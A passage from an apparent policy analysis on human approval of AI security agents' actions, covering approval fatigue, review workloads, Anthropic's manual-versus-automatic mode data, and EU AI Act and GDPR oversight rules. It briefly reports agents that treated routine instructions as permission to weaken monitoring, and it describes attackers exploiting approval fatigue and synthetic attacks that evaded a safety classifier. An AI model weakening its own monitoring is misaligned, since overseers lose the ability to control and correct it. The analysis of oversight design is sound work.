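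The incidents of 2026 support this rule, because an agent that misunderstands its situation is likely to misjudge whether to ask for approval. For example, the OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring would presumably have concluded that they did not need approval.

But designers cannot foresee every dangerous case, and the agent sometimes has useful information about its own uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that agents check in with people more often as tasks become more complex. A company can let an agent request extra approvals when it is uncertain and still follow the agencies' rule, as long as the agent can never waive a required approval.

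Others object that approval cannot keep up with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval is not always the right safeguard. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told NIST that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Perplexity and Anthropic told NIST that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

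People cannot carefully approve every action, as the critics say, but the agencies do not ask them to. If one alert in 200 led to a high-impact request, the average organisation in the Ponemon study, which receives 4,330 alerts a day, would have about 22 requests to review daily. One analyst could spend ten minutes on each. The disagreement over Microsoft's category of "uncertain" actions is harder to resolve, because if the agent decides which actions are uncertain, it will not send its confident mistakes to a person for review.

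Several of the companies making these arguments have a commercial interest in them. Microsoft sells software in which AI handles some approvals, Darktrace sells a product that blocks traffic without waiting for review, and Anthropic sells agents that customers can leave running longer if nobody has to approve each step. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes.

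Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised to defeat it. Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment compared automatic checking with people clicking through a stream of requests, so it did not measure how well an expert would do with 22 important requests and time to investigate them.

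### What EU law requires

The main EU laws contain no general requirement that a person approve a security agent's actions, but they require human involvement in some uses. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed in the EU disagreed about the law, and two of them held views that do not fit it well. One analyst believed that no regulations applied at all, while an engineer considered the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation.

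The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require approval before each action, so supervision with a working stop control could be enough for some systems.

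An ordinary SOC agent probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. That class covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of energy and water supplies, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A system intended to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour is more likely to qualify, because the high-risk list also covers employment. A company that used its security agent to rate staff as possible insider threats would therefore need to check these rules carefully.

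Data-protection law can apply even when the AI Act's oversight duty does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Locking the Dublin clerk's account for an hour probably would not have such an effect, but automatically suspending the clerk without pay probably would. The article allows exceptions, for instance where national law authorises the decision, but requires safeguards.

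European data-protection authorities say human involvement must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who approved a clerk's suspension in three seconds, without opening the case, would probably not meet that standard.
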